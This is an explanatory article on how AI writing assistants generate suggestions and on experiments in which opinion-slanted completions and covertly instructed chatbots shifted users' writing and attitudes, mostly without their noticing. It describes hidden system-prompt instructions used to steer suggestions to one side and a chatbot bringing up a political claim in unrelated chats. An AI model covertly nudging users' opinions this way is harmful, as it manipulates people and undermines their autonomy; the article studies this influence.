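# Manipulation and autonomy in AI writing assistants

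## How writing assistants suggest text, and what manipulation and autonomy mean

An AI writing assistant is software that suggests, completes or rewrites a person's text. It uses a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Phone keyboards, email services and word processors now include these assistants. Most suggestions are routine, such as a greeting or the end of a stock phrase, but when someone is writing about politics or a colleague, a suggestion can express an opinion. In experiments published since 2023, assistants whose suggestions favoured one side changed what people wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards. Whether this counts as manipulation, and whether writers still control their own words, depends partly on how the software chooses what to suggest.

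### From predicted words to whole drafts

The oldest form of assistance is word prediction, which shows one to three likely next words above a phone's keys. Designers long avoided longer suggestions because reading and choosing one could take more time than typing the text, according to *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023).

Reply suggestions came next, when Google launched Smart Reply in November 2015. It offered three short answers to an incoming email, and the user could send any of them with a couple of taps. Within a year it was assisting with 10% of replies sent from the mobile version of Inbox, a Google email app, according to Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), in *Smart Reply*. In May 2018, *Smart Compose* (Wu, 2018) described the Gmail feature of the same name, which suggested how to finish a sentence as the user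 typed it. A completion is text of this kind, which appears at the cursor as a continuation that the user can accept or ignore. By 2019 Smart Compose was saving Gmail's users more than a billion characters of typing a week.

The last form is rewriting, in which the assistant edits a draft the user has already written. The same tools usually also generate drafts from scratch. The amount of text an assistant suggests at once affects the user. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) summarises a study by Fu and colleagues in which suggestions of whole emails turned users into editors and sped them up, while sentence suggestions left them with a greater sense of agency and more original content.

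In 2026, companies widened access to drafting and rewriting tools that they had offered the public for several years. In January, when Gmail had 3 billion users, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced that Help Me Write, which drafts or polishes an email on request, would be free for everyone, starting in the United States. On 10 November, Google (2026) began extending the tool to all adults with work or school accounts. It is on by default, but users and their administrators can turn it off. Apple scheduled iOS 27 for release on 14 September, as Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) reported. 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri* (2026) reported that a test version had a button for drafting and rewriting beside the three predicted words. The button replaced Writing Tools, a rewriting panel that Apple had introduced with iOS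 18. It worked in most apps that use the phone's standard text fields, so people could use it for social media posts as well as emails.

How often people accept these tools' suggestions is harder to determine. Fortune (2026) reported an internal Google figure that 70% of business users who used Help Me Write in Gmail or Google Docs took the suggestion. That figure appears to count people rather than suggestions, and it doesn't show how much they edited the text afterwards. According to *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026), completions at the cursor remain the most common way for AI suggestions to enter people's writing. Most of the argument about influence concerns these completions.

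### How a completion reaches the screen

The example from here on is one completion from a study by Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell University, and his team. They asked people to write short essays on social issues, including whether the death penalty should be illegal, with an AI assistant suggesting text. When a participant typed "In my view," the assistant suggested "the death penalty should be illegal in America because it violates the Eighth ...", followed by a clause on that amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had set up the model to favor making the death penalty illegal. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reproduced the completion.

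The suggested sentence takes a side and gives a reason. The writer has already typed "In my view", so if she accepts the suggestion, the text will present both the position and the reason as her own. The sentence also states the reason as fact, although it is contested. The US Supreme Court has held since 1976 that the death penalty is not in itself unconstitutional.

To produce such a sentence, the software first breaks the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of these, each worked out with the earlier tokens in place:

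$$P(w_1, \dots, w_n \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(w_i \mid c, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens of the continuation and $c$ is the context, which can include more than the words on the line. For Smart Compose, it included the subject line, the email the user was answering, the date and time, and the user's region, so the feature could suggest a New Year greeting in the right month.

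All this yields only probabilities, and a separate rule has to turn them into one piece of text. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes the rule Google used, a procedure called beam search. The software keeps a short list of the most probable partial continuations, extends each with its most likely next tokens, keeps the best few, and repeats until the candidates reach the end of a sentence or a maximum length. It then scores each finished candidate by the logarithm of its probability, adjusted for length. Without this adjustment, long candidates would tend to score worse, because each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one. The user sees only the top candidate, and only if its score is above a threshold.

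Jakesch and colleagues used a different rule in the experimental assistant they built on GPT-3, an OpenAI model. The assistant picked each token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often, so the same opening words could lead to different sentences.

Finally, the interface shows the text to the writer. Many assistants wait for a pause in typing. The one that Jakesch and colleagues built sent its request after 750 milliseconds without typing, and a suggestion began to appear about a second and a half after the writer had stopped. The suggestion appeared letter by letter, with random delays that the researchers had tuned to resemble a person writing alongside. The writer could accept it word by word with the tab key or ask for another. Smart Compose instead sent a request with each new keystroke, and Google required nine in ten responses to arrive within 60 milliseconds, fast enough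 to feel instantaneous.

### A toy example

The selection rule can turn a model's slight preference into completely one-sided suggestions. As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose that after "In my view" a model has only two possible continuations, one against the death penalty with a probability of 52% and one in favour with 48%. If the rule always shows the likelier continuation, a thousand writers will all get the suggestion against the death penalty. If retraining then shifts the probabilities to 48% against and 52% in favour, they will all get the suggestion in favour.

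Drawing at random would instead give about 520 suggestions against and 480 in favour. In practice, designers adjust the draw with a setting called temperature ($T$). The software raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Jakesch and colleagues set $T$ to 0.85, which in the toy case gives roughly 524 to 476. As $T$ falls towards zero, the draw approaches the rule that always shows the more likely side.

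Real software ranks sentences rather than sides, so it can favor the less probable side. For example, the split could still be 52 to 48, but with the 52 points divided evenly among four wordings, at 13 each, and the 48 between two, at 24 each. The two most likely sentences would then both argue for the death penalty, and a rule that shows only the top sentence would show the less probable side every time. A confidence threshold of 30% would suppress all six sentences.

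None of this shows that any product behaves this way on the death penalty. Bhat and colleagues note that the makers of most autocomplete systems on the market claim to avoid overtly political content. They add that even supposedly neutral models have systematic political and moral biases, and that any assistant's suggestions must favor some framings or examples over others.

### Where a lean can enter

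Unwanted suggestions can come from a system's training data. An early prototype of Smart Reply kept proposing "I love you" in answer to almost anything. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) explains that the phrase is very common in email, so the system defaulted to it as a safe choice when its confidence was low. Smart Compose had a more serious version of the problem. Without anyone at Google intending it, the system suggested "him" after a sentence about meeting an investor and "her" after the same sentence about a nurse.

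The engineers fixed these problems by changing how suggestions were selected, leaving the data as it was. For Smart Reply, they lowered the scores of replies that were common across all emails, so that replies suited to the particular email ranked higher. For Smart Compose, they removed every suggestion containing a gendered pronoun. They also found that the Smart Reply model had a strong tendency to suggest positive answers, so someone invited to a meeting might see three ways of saying yes. Kannan and colleagues added a rule "to give the user a real choice". If the top two replies included a yes and none of the top three was a no, the software ran a second search among negative replies only and put the best of them in third place. Selection rules can evidently remove a bias as well as introduce one, but someone has to notice the bias first, and yes and no are easier to recognise than the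 two sides of most public questions.

Developers also commonly fine-tune a finished model by training it further on a smaller set of examples that they prefer, which can shift what it suggests. Google did something similar but milder with Smart Compose. It trained a small extra model on each user's sent mail and blended that model's probabilities with those of the general model. In offline tests, the blend worked best with a weight of 0.4 on the personal model, and after launch users clicked on suggestions about 6% more often. This kind of personalization favors what the writer has said before, so it would presumably make an assistant less likely to steer her towards saying something new.

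Instructions can also shape what an assistant suggests. In most current products, the operator (the company offering the assistant) gives the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally never sees. Jakesch and colleagues similarly inserted a hidden line before the participant's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good for society, or why it is bad. When a participant argued firmly for the opposite view, the model's continuations followed the participant, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, which steered the model back. They had also tried fine-tuning and found it less consistent. This comparison is uncomfortable for anyone worried about deliberate bias, because the method that worked better needed only a couple of lines of text and no retraining.

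The timing and layout of a suggestion can also influence the writer. A completion that appears during a short pause may reach her before she has settled on a sentence of her own, whereas she can compare a later one with what she already had in mind. Kannan and colleagues found that 45% of the Smart Reply suggestions people used came from the first of the three positions, 35% from the second and 20% from the third. The first position always held the reply that the model had scored highest, so these figures don't separate the effect of position from that of reply quality. Three buttons at least let the user see an alternative, unlike a single grey continuation at the cursor. When a tool rewrites text, layout also affects whether the user can see what has changed. The version of Apple's tool that 9to5Mac tried had a before-and-after view and an undo button.

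The death penalty sentence favoured one side because researchers had instructed the model to do so. A skew in the training data, or a rule that shows only the top candidate, could have produced the same sentence, and the writer would have seen no difference. The term "biased assistant" covers all these cases because it means an assistant whose suggestions favour one side of a question, whether or not anyone intended it.

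### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

Persuading someone, in the ordinary sense, means openly giving her reasons or evidence and leaving her to weigh them. A friend who tells the essay writer that executions violate the Eighth Amendment, and explains why, is persuading her. Coercion changes her options instead. An employer who threatens to fire her unless she signs a petition against the death penalty gives her a reason to sign, but no reason to think executions are wrong. Manipulation is harder to define. The word already implies a fault, so a working definition is influence that is wrongful or defective in a way that open persuasion is not, but philosophers disagree about what the defect is.

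The completion is clearly not coercion, because the writer can dismiss it without penalty by continuing to type. It somewhat resembles persuasion, since it contains a reason she can read and reject, but nobody has addressed her with an argument. The assistant presents the sentence as a guess at what she was about to say, in her own first person, and she cannot know that hidden instructions determined which side it took.

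Researchers haven't settled on a word for this either. Jakesch and colleagues call it "latent persuasion". In conventional persuasion, they write, a persuader crafts a message for an audience, whereas a language model can shift opinion just by making some views easier to express than others, possibly by accident and without even its developers knowing. Naaman, a co-author, later told Science News that it was "the subtlest of manipulations". The choice of word matters because most people think persuasion is generally permissible and manipulation generally is not.

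The usual worry about manipulation is that it damages autonomy, which in plain terms means governing one's own beliefs, choices and words.

### Expressed opinion and attitude

A biased assistant could affect both the expressed opinion and the writer's attitude, which are easy to confuse. The expressed opinion is the position that readers or a classifier judge a text to take. The writer's attitude is the position she reports holding when asked separately.

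Jakesch and colleagues measured both expressed opinion and attitude. To measure expressed opinion, they split participants' posts into sentences and had 500 outside judges label the sentences as arguing that social media is good for society, bad for society, both or neither. When more than one judge labeled a sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. To measure attitude, they asked participants in a survey whether, overall, they would say social media is good for society. They did not ask this straight after the writing task, to reduce the chance that participants would give the answer they thought the researchers wanted. In this kind of work, an attitude shift is the difference in reported attitude that an experiment attributes to the assistant, typically by comparing people who wrote with it to a control group who wrote alone.

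People can accept a suggestion without changing their view, and their view can change even if they don't accept it. One supporter of the death penalty might press the tab key to finish a tedious essay and report the same view she held before. Another might ignore the suggestion and write three paragraphs in favour of executions, but end up less sure that she supports them.

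## Experiments in which biased completions changed writers' attitudes

Before 2023, researchers had shown that a slanted assistant could change what people wrote in film and restaurant reviews. Jakesch and colleagues found in an experiment that one could also change what people thought about a public question, and a larger study in 2026 found the same on five more topics. It is less clear how big the effect would be outside an experiment, or how long it would last.

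### Essays about social media

The 2023 team recruited 1,506 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society and wrote a reply of at least five sentences. The researchers randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that argued in favour of social media, and 491 to write with one that argued against it. They chose a topic on which few people had entrenched views, which probably made attitudes easier to change than on a topic such as abortion.

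People who wrote without an assistant argued that social media is bad for society in 38% of their sentences and that it is good in 28%. Compared with this control group, people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely to argue that it is good (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30), and people with the critical assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is bad (95% confidence interval 1.79 to 2.24).

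Some participants were probably in a hurry and took whatever the assistant offered. To check this, the researchers scored each text from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (it is good) and compared participants by how long they took. The assistants moved the score by 0.29 on average, by 0.38 among people who finished in less than 160 seconds, and by 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27) among people who took four to six minutes. Convenience therefore explains only part of the effect on the text. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

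The survey afterwards measured attitudes. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. To compare effects across different scales, researchers often divide the difference between two groups' average answers by the standard deviation ($s$), which measures how widely individual answers spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}}}{s}$$

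The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these figures. With about 500 people in each group, the standard error is roughly $\sqrt{1/500 + 1/500}$, or 0.063, so the 95% intervals are about 0.10 to 0.34 and 0.07 to 0.31. These effects are small by the usual conventions. The effect on the text was more than twice as large, at 0.5 standard deviations.

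Using two assistants with opposite biases made the experiment more convincing. Any assistant might make writers more careful or more bored, but those effects wouldn't push one group towards approval and the other towards disapproval.

The researchers didn't ask for opinions before the task, because stating a view might have committed participants to it. Instead they asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand, but the assistant had affected even those recollections, by 14% of a standard deviation. The comparison between groups doesn't depend on the recollections, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average. But without a reliable record of participants' earlier opinions, the researchers couldn't identify which individuals changed their minds.

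Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with it, 10% said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. When the researchers asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed their argument, 34% of the first group and about 20% of the second said yes. These figures have no baseline because nobody in the experiment used an even-handed assistant, and some people would presumably call even-handed suggestions unbalanced too. Asked what they thought the study was for, only about 14% of participants mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions, so it is unlikely that most of the shift came from people trying to give the expected answer.

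### Completions compared with a list of arguments

The death penalty completion comes from the larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), which reported two experiments with 2,582 people in total. The researchers preregistered both experiments, putting their plans on record before collecting the data.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in education. One group wrote alone. Another wrote with an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, that favoured testing and suggested phrases of about 24 words as they typed. The third group read a list of the assistant's arguments, then wrote without it. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question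 about testing with questions on unrelated topics to disguise the study's purpose.

People who had written with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than people who had written alone. Dolan and Science News both report this figure, but neither gives a confidence interval. The list of arguments changed attitudes less than the completions did.

Reading the arguments in a list changed people's attitudes less than seeing them in completions, so new information alone doesn't explain the effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that the influence comes partly from people including biased viewpoints in their own writing.

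That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the two groups differed in more than whether they could accept the text. Readers of the list saw the arguments once, before they had written anything. The other group saw arguments repeatedly while working out what to say, and each one continued a sentence they had begun. Timing or repetition could have made the completions more persuasive even to writers who never accepted one. The experiment shows that the format of the arguments matters, but not which feature of the format is responsible.

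### Four more topics and two warnings

In the second experiment, the researchers added the baseline missing from the first by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. They then assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now built on GPT-4, gave suggestions that favored the liberal side on some topics and the conservative side on others.

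People who used the assistant moved from their earlier position towards the assistant's, while the control group did not move, so the result can't be explained by differences between the groups at the start. It also makes it harder to argue that the 2023 result was limited to social media or to one political direction. The participants' essays moved towards the assistant's position too, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*. Again, few people noticed. Science News reported that about three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and Dolan adds that most denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

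The researchers expected people to resist the influence if they knew about it, since similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. They told some participants before the writing task that the assistant would be biased, and told others immediately after the task that it had been. Neither message reduced the shift in attitudes, and Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that "nothing helped".

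Participants who were warned about the assistant's bias still shifted their attitudes, which is evidence against the explanation that they were reporting whatever they thought the researchers wanted. If they had been, they would have taken the warning as a hint to resist the bias.

It is less certain that the warnings had no effect at all. With a control group, an unwarned group and two warned ones, each group would have had about 270 people if they were equal in size. Suppose that individual changes in opinion had a standard deviation of one point. The margin of error on the difference between two groups' average shifts would then be

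$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{270} + \frac{1}{270}} \approx 0.17 \text{ points.}$$

If the shift without a warning was again about half a point, a one-third reduction could easily have gone undetected, but the removal of all or nearly all of the shift would have been clear. The result is therefore good evidence that these warnings don't eliminate the shift, and weaker evidence that they have no effect.

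Accounts of the warning's wording differ. Science News likens it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which many users have learned to ignore. Naaman and Williams-Ceci describe a stronger warning, which said directly that the assistant was biased. They are probably right, since they ran the study. If so, the warning's failure is more worrying, because few companies would put such a blunt notice on their own product.

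### The people who accepted nothing

In the first experiment, about 30% of the participants with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and Dolan reports that the shift occurred among them too. This finding implies that merely reading a suggestion can change someone's mind, but it is less secure than the main result.

Random assignment made the people with an assistant similar, on average, to the people without one. But those who refused every suggestion selected themselves, so random assignment didn't make them comparable to the whole control group. They should be compared with the members of the control group who would have refused every suggestion if they had seen any, and there is no way to identify those people.

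The error could go in either direction. In 2023, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer of its suggestions. If the same happened with the essays on testing, those who refused suggestions were more hostile to tests than average before they began. They might, for illustration, have started at 2.6 on the five-point scale and been moved to 2.9 by the assistant, while the control group averaged 3.0. They would then appear 0.1 points further from the assistant's position than the control group, despite having moved 0.3 points towards it, and the reported shift would be an underestimate. But some people may have ignored the suggestions because they already liked standardized tests and had plenty to say. They would look as if the assistant had persuaded them, which would make the reported shift an overestimate.

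Measuring opinions beforehand, as the second experiment did, accounts for differences in starting opinions, but people who refuse suggestions might have changed their views differently anyway. Williams-Ceci worded the claim carefully when she told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could describe the average of the whole group. She concluded only that exposure "may be enough".

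### From the experiments to ordinary writing

In both studies the researchers made the assistant as one-sided as they could, to find out what such a tool can do. Judges in the 2023 experiment rated 86% of the complete sentences the assistant suggested as supporting the intended side. Jakesch and colleagues expect most products to lean less heavily and less consistently. Neither study compared a strong slant with a mild one, so the effect of a mild slant might be proportionally smaller or close to zero. Bhat and colleagues likewise say their work has the strongest implications for assistants that offer opinionated suggestions. Naaman, though, said in a statement quoted by Scientific American that bias explicitly built into AI interactions had become "a very plausible scenario".

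The participants were not typical writers. Those in the 2023 study earned $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and their posts went into a simulated discussion. *Biased AI Autocomplete Shifts People's Opinions, and Warnings Do Not Help* (2026) reports that its participants also came from online pools. People writing to an employer or a local newspaper have more reason to check that each sentence expresses what they mean. They would probably accept fewer suggestions, but the result for participants who accepted none, if it holds up, suggests that this may not fully protect them from a change in attitude.

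The two studies are also not fully independent, because four of the 2026 paper's six authors had worked on the 2023 one. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reported that the same group had also repeated its original result on a second topic. Repetition across topics, models and essay questions makes a fluke unlikely, but it wouldn't reveal a flaw that all the experiments share, such as something about paid participants or the way the group's software presents suggestions. A replication by an unconnected team, with an even-handed assistant as an extra comparison, would be more informative than testing another topic.

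A more basic problem with applying these experiments to ordinary life is that the researchers told every participant to write about the issue on which the assistant was biased. A study of chatbots shows how much assigning the topic can matter.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) examines how much a company could change users' political views through less obvious persuasion.

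The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was to do this only in passing, when the conversation offered a natural opening, and at most once in a relevant session. The other participants used an unmodified version. At the end, some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view of the policy.

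The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (interval 0 to 0.069), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412). Velez and colleagues also treated one survey item, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot proposal. Covert persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7), which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

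One reason for the gap is that participants rarely encountered the covert message. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversation for only a third of the participants with the hidden instruction. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen. Even so, 40% of the group with the hidden instruction never encountered the subject, and it came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

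This doesn't explain everything. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of receiving at least one persuasive message by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an estimate for the people whom the message actually reached:

$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07 \text{ standard deviations.}$$

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert messages were also short. In conversations where basic income came up, the text naming it had a median length of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. Length probably matters, because much of a chatbot's persuasive power seems to come from how much information it can supply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI systems beat skilled human persuaders largely by producing more information more quickly. After coaching,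 expert humans could tie with an AI if the researchers limited it to human speeds and message lengths.

### Why completions are different from a chatbot's asides

A chatbot can promote a view covertly only when the subject comes up, but someone using a writing assistant has already chosen the subject. The assistant can therefore offer her one relevant argument after another while she is deciding her position. Unlike a chatbot's passing remark, any argument she accepts also becomes part of a text that she presents as her own view.

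In a side experiment before their main test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to present social media more positively to some participants, and it gave the rest a balanced appraisal. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations (0.095 to 0.240). The 2023 writing assistant, which also had a hidden instruction, had moved them by 0.22 on the same subject. So secrecy alone doesn't make persuasion weak. The covert messages about basic income had little effect mainly because they were rare and brief.

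The table sets the main estimates side by side. The intervals for the 2023 study are the approximations worked out above.

| Study | What participants did | Comparison | Attitude shift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote with an assistant that favoured social media | Writing alone | 0.22 SD | 0.10 to 0.34 |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Wrote with an assistant that criticised social media | Writing alone | 0.19 SD | 0.07 to 0.31 |
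| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Wrote with an assistant that favoured standardized tests | Writing alone | Nearly 0.5 points out of 5 | — |
| Velez and colleagues | Discussed social media with a covertly favourable chatbot | A balanced chatbot | 0.168 SD | 0.095 to 0.240 |
| Velez and colleagues | Had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income | A chat about autumn | 0.36 SD (0.49 points out of 5) | 0.305 to 0.412 |
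| Velez and colleagues | Used a covertly persuasive chatbot for eight weeks | An unmodified chatbot | 0.034 SD (0.05 points out of 5) | 0.000 to 0.069 |

Writing one essay with biased completions shifted people's attitudes about as far on a five-point scale as one open argument with a chatbot did. The comparison is rough because the topics and survey questions differed. But if it is approximately right, biased completions strongly influence people who are writing about the relevant issue, and most of them don't notice.

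Neither of the studies on completions measured how often people write about such issues with an assistant running. In the chatbot study, abortion accounted for 0.04% of conversations and immigration for 0.3%. Email may be no more political, and someone could easily go months without typing an opinion on the death penalty into Gmail. For the average user of a biased assistant, the effect on any one issue might therefore be closer to the 1 point found for the covert chatbot than to the 21 points found for the open conversation.

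A small average effect can matter when many people use the same tool. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. Velez and colleagues also accept that an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election. Completions could change that many minds only if enough voters wrote about the candidates with a slanted assistant and the shift lasted until they voted.

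The two kinds of tool may also differ in how easily users detect the bias. People with the covert chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, by 0.12 standard deviations, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. This comparison measures awareness better than the studies of completions do, because the control group used an unmodified version of the same chatbot. The differences were small, but they might noticeably reduce revenue for a company with millions of users. It is unknown whether bias in a writing assistant would have a similar effect.

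### How long the shift lasts

Neither study of completions followed its participants beyond the survey after the writing task. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their participants' attitudes was probably temporary, but they were judging the likely harm to participants and had no later measurement to support this.

The best available evidence on how long such effects last comes from conversations with chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had British adults discuss a political issue for nine minutes on average with a chatbot that tried to change their minds. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained. In the side experiment on social media by Velez and colleagues, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations after three weeks, so about 60% remained.

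If completions followed the same pattern, a shift of half a point would shrink to about 0.3 points after three weeks and 0.2 after a month. The shift might fade faster than that, because a 24-word completion contains few of the facts that someone may remember from a long conversation. But it might also last longer, because the writer has put the position in writing under her own name, and people often try to stay consistent with what they have said publicly.

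It is also not known whether repeated use would make the shift grow. Jakesch and colleagues warn that their single session could understate the influence of a tool that people use every day. The chatbot study doesn't support that worry. Its weekly surveys found no detectable effect at any point and no clear build-up over time, and the participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings were no more persuaded than the rest. But the study isn't a strong test, because even the third of participants with the most openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks, while a biased writing assistant could make that many suggestions in a single paragraph.

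Following participants up to see how long the influence lasts would be simple in practice, since the 2026 team had already surveyed its participants twice, several weeks apart. The obstacle is partly ethical, because researchers would have to delay telling people what the assistant had done and leave them with the altered opinion in the meantime. After the 2023 experiment, the researchers invited participants back for a debriefing, which 1,469 people completed. It explained what the assistant had done and gave a nonpartisan overview of the arguments on both sides.

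## How suggestions alter the process of writing

A survey after the writing task can detect an attitude shift, but not what happened during the writing. To study that, Bhat and colleagues asked 19 people from the US and UK to write an opinion about social media with an assistant whose suggestions were for or against it. Straight afterwards, they interviewed each person over a replay of the session, pausing at key moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, to ask what the writer had been thinking. They also analysed interaction logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. The writer had an assistant in 829 of them.

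### Reactive writing

In classical theories of writing, such as Flower and Hayes's cognitive process model, writing begins with the writer's own memory. The topic and audience prompt her to recall something, which gives her an idea. She then puts the idea into words, writes it down and evaluates the result. Someone writing about the death penalty might remember a news story about a wrongful conviction, decide that the risk of executing an innocent person is her main objection, and only then look for words to express it.

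Participants writing with an assistant often began evaluating text much earlier in the process. They asked themselves whether they agreed with the suggested sentence, rather than asking what they thought. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing" and describe it in three stages: attention capture, agreement-governed inclusion and post-hoc personalization.

The suggestions captured participants' attention because the assistant offered text whenever someone paused for about two seconds, and people often pause to think. Participants were recalling their own experiences, such as making friends during the pandemic, when a suggestion interrupted them. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," said one participant, a trained writer who started typing faster to keep suggestions from appearing.

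In agreement-governed inclusion, participants accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, even if it wasn't what they had wanted to say. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Polished wording also encouraged participants to accept suggestions, and some took it as a sign of expertise. As their trust grew, participants read less carefully, and one described pressing tab before reaching the end of the sentence.

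In post-hoc personalization, writers adapted suggestions after accepting them. One participant accepted a suggestion that "overall, social media is good for society", deleted "overall" because the benefits might not outweigh the harms, and kept the rest of the claim, explaining it from personal experience.

Suggestions could also change an essay when the writer rejected them. Two participants who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments to its points. Similarly, a supporter of the death penalty who had meant to write about deterrence might dismiss the completion about the Eighth Amendment but then spend a paragraph defending executions as constitutional.

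Suggestions took up a lot of the writing time recorded in the logs. People with an assistant accepted an average of 31% of their text from it, but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone (roughly 249 seconds versus 269). Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 of the 249 seconds. Bhat and colleagues calculated that the control group's pauses would have triggered suggestions for only 72 seconds, and they attribute the difference to time spent reading and evaluating suggestions. Some of the difference was probably time spent waiting, since the text appeared letter by letter.

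The interviews are weaker evidence of what people would have written without the assistant. Participants described their plans after the assistant had already influenced them, and in the 2023 experiment a biased assistant distorted people's memories of their earlier opinions. The researchers also chose an assistant that made frequent, strongly opinionated suggestions, which they acknowledge may exaggerate how often reactive writing occurs with ordinary tools.

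### Why writers felt in control

Participants told the interviewers that they had been fully in control, mainly because they could reject, edit or delete anything the assistant offered. One recognised that the essay had drifted from a neutral starting position, but was comfortable with this because they could always take the text back. Another said the assistant had not influenced them, because they had turned down some suggestions.

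Writers in other studies gave similar reasons. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a study of creative writing with AI, one participant said that deleting a few sentences proved they were in control. Most participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) felt strong ownership of their text because they could write it themselves and choose whether to take help. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), even people who had used a lot of AI text said they adapted it to their own voice.

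These writers were right that they could remove any sentence, but they had much less control over which ideas they considered. If every completion opposes the death penalty, a writer can reject them all and still never see an argument in favour unless she thinks of one herself. Bhat and colleagues suggest that feeling in control may have made this selection of ideas harder to notice, and made people more comfortable accepting suggestions from an opinionated assistant.

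Some of the same participants complained that the suggestions rushed or distracted them, so they evidently felt less control over their attention than over the finished essay. Interviews can't settle the philosophical question of whether control over the finished essay is enough for autonomy.

### Suggested topics and written topics

Bhat and colleagues examined whether suggestions affected essays on a larger scale. They used language models to sort the text in the logs into 20 topics, such as loneliness, misinformation and privacy, then compared how often the assistant suggested each topic with how much people wrote about it.

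When a topic's share of the suggestions was 10 percentage points higher, its share of the essays was 6.4 points higher (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 7.2). For example, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in the essays written with it. The writers typed about half of that text themselves.

Another analysis, which compared individual writers, found that each suggestion a person saw on a topic was associated with 4.43 more words about it in their essay (4.14 to 4.72), including 1.95 words they had typed themselves (1.79 to 2.11).

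The researchers also calculated an odds ratio, which compares the odds of writing about a topic with and without having seen a suggestion on it:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability that someone who saw a suggestion wrote about the topic, and $p_0$ is the probability for someone who didn't. The odds ratio was 3.97 for the whole essay and 1.65 for the text people wrote themselves. If 10% of people would write about a topic without seeing a suggestion on it, then 31% of those who saw one would do so at an odds ratio of 3.97, and 15% at 1.65.

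These figures don't prove that suggestions caused people to change topic, because the assistant bases its suggestions on what the writer has already typed. Someone who starts a sentence about teenagers who can't put down their phones will probably see a suggestion about addiction, and would probably have written about addiction anyway.

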